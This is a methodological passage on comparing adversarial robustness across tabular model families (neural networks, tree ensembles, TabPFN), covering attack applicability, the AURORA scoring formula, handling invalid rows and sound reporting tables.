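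Even within one model family, the same defence can have opposite effects. Adversarial training had opposite effects on RLN and STG, as did retraining with Square Attack examples on XGBoost and the random forest. Training can also change which model is easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for another model. In the 2023 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues, VIME ranked on average as the easiest of three networks to fool this way after standard training, but as the hardest in every scenario after adversarial training.

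A defence can also seem to protect one model family but not another just because the evaluator attacked them differently. Suppose a lender uses the small logistic model from the earlier rounding example alongside a single tree that approves incomes of at least 44,300. An applicant earns 42,000 and can overstate this by up to 3,000. Without rounding, PGD defeats the logistic model and an exact search defeats the tree. When the lender rounds incomes to the nearest 1,000 for both models, PGD fails on the logistic model because its gradient is zero, while the exact search still defeats the tree. The evaluator would conclude that rounding protects the logistic model but not the tree, even though both models would approve the applicant at a reported income of 44,500.

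Some defences have no counterpart in another model family. For example, the robust splitting that Gerlach and colleagues tested works by choosing split thresholds, which neural networks do not have.

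## Reporting results when the attacks differ by model family

Few studies of tabular attacks report enough to compare defended models. Only 19 of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed tested any defence, usually just one. Another 15 only acknowledged that defences matter, often leaving them to future work, and the remaining 19 did neither. Adversarial training or a variant appears in 18 of the papers. Only 15 papers tested whether adversarial examples made for one model fool another.

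*TabAttackBench*, the benchmark by He and colleagues, avoids gaps in its results by using only models that every attack can run on. These are logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformers, all of which are differentiable. The benchmark runs a random-noise baseline and five white-box attacks on them: FGSM, PGD, BIM (PGD without the random start), DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (C&W). DeepFool and C&W search for the smallest change that causes an error. The benchmark includes no tree ensembles or defences, and He and colleagues list defences, black-box attacks and adaptive attacks as future work.

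Reports should give clean accuracy beside attack success rates, even when no results are missing. On the software dataset jm1, the C&W attack has a 19.25% success rate against logistic regression, but its average change to the rows is zero. The model is 80.75% accurate on clean rows, so the "successes" are the rows it already misclassified.

### Different meanings of a dash

Rajhans and Khawarev ran gradient attacks only on their neural network and query attacks only on their trees. On the UNSW-NB15 intrusion data, the network's Robustness Index was 0.692 under FGSM, and the random forest's was 0.184 under Square Attack. These figures don't show that the network is more robust, because both the model and the attack differ, and Square Attack might have done as much damage to the network.

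One column of the results table uses FGSM for the network and ZOO for the trees. For phishing pages, it lists an index of 0.610 for the network and 0.980 for XGBoost, which makes XGBoost look much safer. Under Square Attack, XGBoost's index is 0.362, which would put it below the network.

The study supports comparisons between two attacks on the same model, and between the random forest and XGBoost under the same attack. It provides no basis for ranking the network against the trees on any dataset, and it has no results for the network on NF-ToN-IoT or HIKARI-2021.

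The dashes in the table have at least three meanings. PGD has a dash for the random forest because a forest has no useful gradient. Square Attack has one for the network because Rajhans and Khawarev chose not to run it. On NF-ToN-IoT, the network has a whole row of dashes, which they attribute to a lack of computing power.

A cell marked "not applicable" means that the attack can't run on that model, which is no evidence that the model resists it. Other attacks give an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, but the true value could be anywhere between zero and that bound. A number from another family can't fill the cell, because it measures a different model. If an evaluator runs PGD on a surrogate and tests the resulting rows on a forest, the result belongs in a column for transfer attacks.

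A clearer table would use "cannot run" for a forest under PGD and "not run" for a test that someone skipped. If an attack ran and failed, the table should report a number for it, with the steps or queries used. If an exact search ran out of time on some inputs, the cell should give a range.

### AURORA's single score

AURORA, the tool by Silva and colleagues, combines the results of several attacks into one score. Its five attacks are C&W, Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, ZOO and A2PM. C&W needs gradients, while the others need only the model's outputs. A2PM uses information about the distribution of the data to change numbers and swap categories. The score is

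100 − (S + M + D) / 3,

where S is the share of rows that the attack pushes into a chosen class, M is the share of predictions that change, and D is the relative loss of accuracy, all in per cent. The standard score averages the results over all attacks. The worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each objective.

Silva and colleagues used AURORA to test CatBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, on 1,000 rows of network traffic. Clean accuracy was 99.3%. The A2PM attack reduced it to 11.3%, while the ZOO attack changed no predictions. With attacks suited to tabular data, CatBoost's standard score was 65 ("robust" on AURORA's scale) and its worst-case score was 13 ("not robust").

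Much of the tree model's higher score comes from including ZOO, an attack that is useless against trees. Averaging the published results with ZOO counted as zero gives about 66, close to the reported 65. Without ZOO, the average is about 54, which would lower the model's AURORA grade to "moderately robust".

Leaving out an attack can also distort a comparison between families. C&W can't run on CatBoost, so AURORA omits it there. Suppose CatBoost and a network both average 65 under the other four attacks, but the network scores only 15 under C&W. The network's average over five attacks is 55, so it gets a lower grade than CatBoost because it was tested with an extra attack.

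The worst-case score avoids the averaging problem, but it is based on the one attack that is strongest across the whole set of rows. Using the strongest attack on each row would give a tighter bound.

### Discounting invalid rows

AURORA reduces S and M when an attack makes large changes. Let d be the distance between the original and altered rows, and T the largest distance that AURORA considers plausible. The weight is

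w = 1 if d ≤ T,

w = 1 − 0.9(d − T)/T if T < d ≤ 2T,

w = T / (20(d − 1.5T)) if d > 2T.

The distance d combines the scaled changes in numerical features with the number of category indicators that change. The threshold T is two indicator changes per categorical feature plus the sum of the numerical features' absolute medians. Each encoding error, such as two active categories at once, adds a penalty to d, but only if d already exceeds T.

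Without constraints, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of CatBoost's predictions. Its distance was 147.22 and T was 4.03, so w is about 0.0014 and M falls to 0.12%.

A gradual discount is useful when nobody has a complete list of feature constraints, since a row just past the limit keeps most of its weight. It also keeps some record of a weakness that a strict rule would remove. However, the result is no longer a count of successful attacks. A hundred impossible rows with a weight of 0.1 count as ten successes, although no attacker could submit them, while a distant but possible row that would fool the real system counts as less than one. A discounted result is therefore not an upper bound on robust accuracy.

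The discount also misses some invalid rows. A badly coded row close to the original keeps its full weight, and so does a loan with the wrong instalment, which AURORA doesn't check. The distance is a median over an attack's rows, so they all get the same weight, plausible or not.

D has no discount. With the unconstrained attacks, CatBoost's worst-case score is 73, almost entirely because D is 81.07%, even though it comes from rows that Silva and colleagues consider unrealistic. S and M are both below 0.2%. The standard score for these attacks is 83, or "very robust", compared with 65 for the constrained ones. Silva and colleagues warn that unsuitable attacks could lead a user to misjudge a model in this way.

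Excluding invalid rows can mean either counting them as failed attacks or dropping them from the total. Suppose an attack on 100 correctly rejected applications produces 80 invalid rows and 20 valid ones, 15 of which gain approval. If the invalid rows count as failed attacks, as in the work of Simonetto and colleagues, robust accuracy is 85%. If the evaluator drops them, robust accuracy is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

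*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses the CaFA attack to compare a neural network with kernel machines, which predict from similarities to training rows. It drops attacked rows that violate the mined constraints and reports accuracy on the rest. The kernel machines do better on phishing and bank-marketing data, and the network does better on census data. But CaFA may produce valid rows from different original rows on each model, so the accuracies could cover different samples.

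Counting invalid rows as failed attacks keeps the sample the same for every model and ensures that the measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the true value. Reports should give the share of valid outputs next to robust accuracy, because high robust accuracy with few valid outputs suggests that the attack couldn't satisfy the constraints.

### A worked reporting table

In this invented example, the lender tests three undefended models on the same 1,000 applications that should be rejected. Each model's threshold gives the same false-positive rate, so a model can't score well just by rejecting more people. Accuracy and validity are percentages.

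| Model | Clean accuracy | Family-specific attack | Shared attack | Best transfer | Worst case per row | Valid outputs | Budget (L∞) | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 70 | 22 | 35 | 41 | At most 17 | 96 | 0.1 | 5 trainings |
| XGBoost | 71 | 30–34 | 45 | 38 | 30–33 | 100 | 0.1 | 5 trainings |
| TabPFN | 69 | 28 | 26 | 19 | At most 14 | 94 | 0.1 | 5 contexts |

The family-specific attack is a constrained gradient attack for the network, an exact search for XGBoost, and a gradient attack through the context rows for TabPFN. The shared attack is MOEVA with 10,000 queries per row. For a defended model, the evaluator would adapt each attack to the defence and add a second row of results, so that readers can compare the model with and without the defence.

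The network's worst-case accuracy is lower than its accuracy under any single attack because the attacks succeed on different rows. For XGBoost, the exact search proved that 30% of the applications were robust, flipped 37% and left 4% undecided. The other attacks flipped a quarter of the undecided applications, so the share that is robust lies between 30% and 33%.

Replayed examples reduced TabPFN's accuracy to 19%, while an attack using the model's own gradients reduced it only to 28%, so the gradient attack needs more work. A random-noise control like that of Nassiri and colleagues would help show whether the gradient attack found a useful direction at all.

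Published results can fill part of such a table. For the random forest in the loan experiment by Djilani and colleagues, the cell for a tree-specific attack would be "not run", and the worst case would be 6.5% or less, based on the replayed examples.

The budget column should state the norm and feature scaling, and the budget should be the same for every model. In their preprint, He and colleagues looked for the budget ε at which each attack's success levelled off. They call it unsound to compare models at separately chosen budgets, and they use one standard value per attack in their later comparisons.

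An attack that succeeds within a small perturbation budget ε should also count as a success at every larger budget, so the success rate should not fall as ε grows. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, BIM's success rate against a transformer fell from 100% to about 40% as ε increased. He et al. removed such drops by using smaller steps and more iterations.

Results also vary with the training run, the sample of rows, the attack's random choices and, for a foundation model, the draw of context rows. Biloš and colleagues offer a good example of how to report this variation. They compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets with ten seeds each, and gave a 95% interval for the paired difference. However, most of their tests corrupt the context or transform features and aren't evasion attacks.

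The largest difference between the models under attack is 0.046 in TabPFN's favour, but TabPFN already led by 0.026 on clean data. The paper says that TabPFN wins under every attack, but in another condition the interval for the difference runs from −0.014 to 0.051, so it is unclear which model is better there.

### Matching claims to evidence

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
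|---|---|---|
| Adaptive PGD on defended networks only | An upper bound for those networks | Whether the defence helps trees or foundation models |
| The same query attack on every family | An upper bound for each model, and a comparison of how many rows this attack flipped | Which model is more robust |
| Exact search on a tree ensemble | The ensemble's robust accuracy on those rows, or a range if the search left some undecided | The robustness of other families |

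If adaptive PGD breaks a defended network, the defence doesn't protect every tabular classifier, though it might still help a forest. If PGD fails, the evaluators can report that this attack, with these settings, didn't break the defence on this network.

Researchers who run the same query attack on each model family, such as the label-only method in *Boundary on the Table*, can report results like "with 10,000 queries per row, the attack flipped fewer of XGBoost's decisions than the neural network's". Such results are useful when real attackers have similar access. They don't rank the models' robustness, because the attack may search one model less effectively than another.

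An exact search on one model can support a ranking when combined with a successful attack on the other, as in Zaro's experiment. In the invented table, XGBoost is robust on at least 30% of rows and the network on at most 17%. With 1,000 rows, sampling error is about three percentage points on each figure, so XGBoost is more robust under these constraints and this budget. TabPFN and the network have only upper bounds, 14% and 17%, so the table doesn't show which of them is more robust.

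Claims about a defence's benefit also need care, because attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy. If those bounds are 10% for an undefended network and 40% for the defended one, the apparent gain is 30 points. But the true figures could be 0% and 40%, or 10% and 0%, so the defence could have added as much as 40 points or removed as much as 10. Strong attacks on both versions make a loss less likely, but only a lower bound on the defended model's robust accuracy can rule it out.

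### Whether full testing costs too much

Testing every family thoroughly can take a lot of time and work. An exact search took 52 minutes per row on one large tree ensemble, and a foundation model has to process its context to make predictions. Each defence also needs a skilled person to design an adaptive attack. But this is less of a reason to leave out a whole family, because an evaluator can usually test fewer rows instead.

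Rajhans and Khawarev did not attack the network on NF-ToN-IoT or HIKARI-2021 because they wanted to attack the full test set and had only CPUs. They sampled 40,000 rows from the first dataset and 20,000 from the second, so the 80/20 split they used for UNSW-NB15 would give test sets of 8,000 and 4,000 rows. They did attack the network on UNSW-NB15, whose test set has about 16,500 rows. On NF-ToN-IoT, ten PGD steps at ten budgets would take 800,000 gradient computations through a network with fewer than 3,000 weights, which an ordinary CPU should finish in seconds or minutes. They could also have used 300 rows, as they did for most of the attacks on trees.

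The cheapest sound comparison across families would use about 300 randomly chosen rows, with the same constraints and budget for every model:

1. Run a gradient attack on the network and the foundation model, adapted to any defence.
2. Run a leaf-by-leaf search on the tree ensemble, including any detector or other added component.
3. Replay every successful row on the other models and check its validity again.
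4. Run one constrained query attack on the rows that each model still classifies correctly.
5. Count a row as lost if any valid attack flips it, and mark every test that didn't run.

Replaying takes the least compute of any step. With three models, each target classifies at most 600 rows, two for each original row. Running the query attack only on the remaining rows saves time, as it does in CAA, but gives up the separate column for a shared attack. The evaluator can check that the query attack ran long enough by giving it ten times as many queries on a small subset.

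This minimum gives an upper bound for every model but doesn't rank them. To claim that the trees are more robust, the evaluator has to add an exact search. With a limit of one minute per row, searching 300 rows takes at most five hours, and any rows left undecided widen the range.

A team that can't test every model family can still publish a sound result by testing one family well and naming it in the claim. For example, a team that tested only a neural network can report that the defence raised that network's measured robust accuracy, but it would also need experiments on trees to claim that the defence protects tabular classifiers in general.
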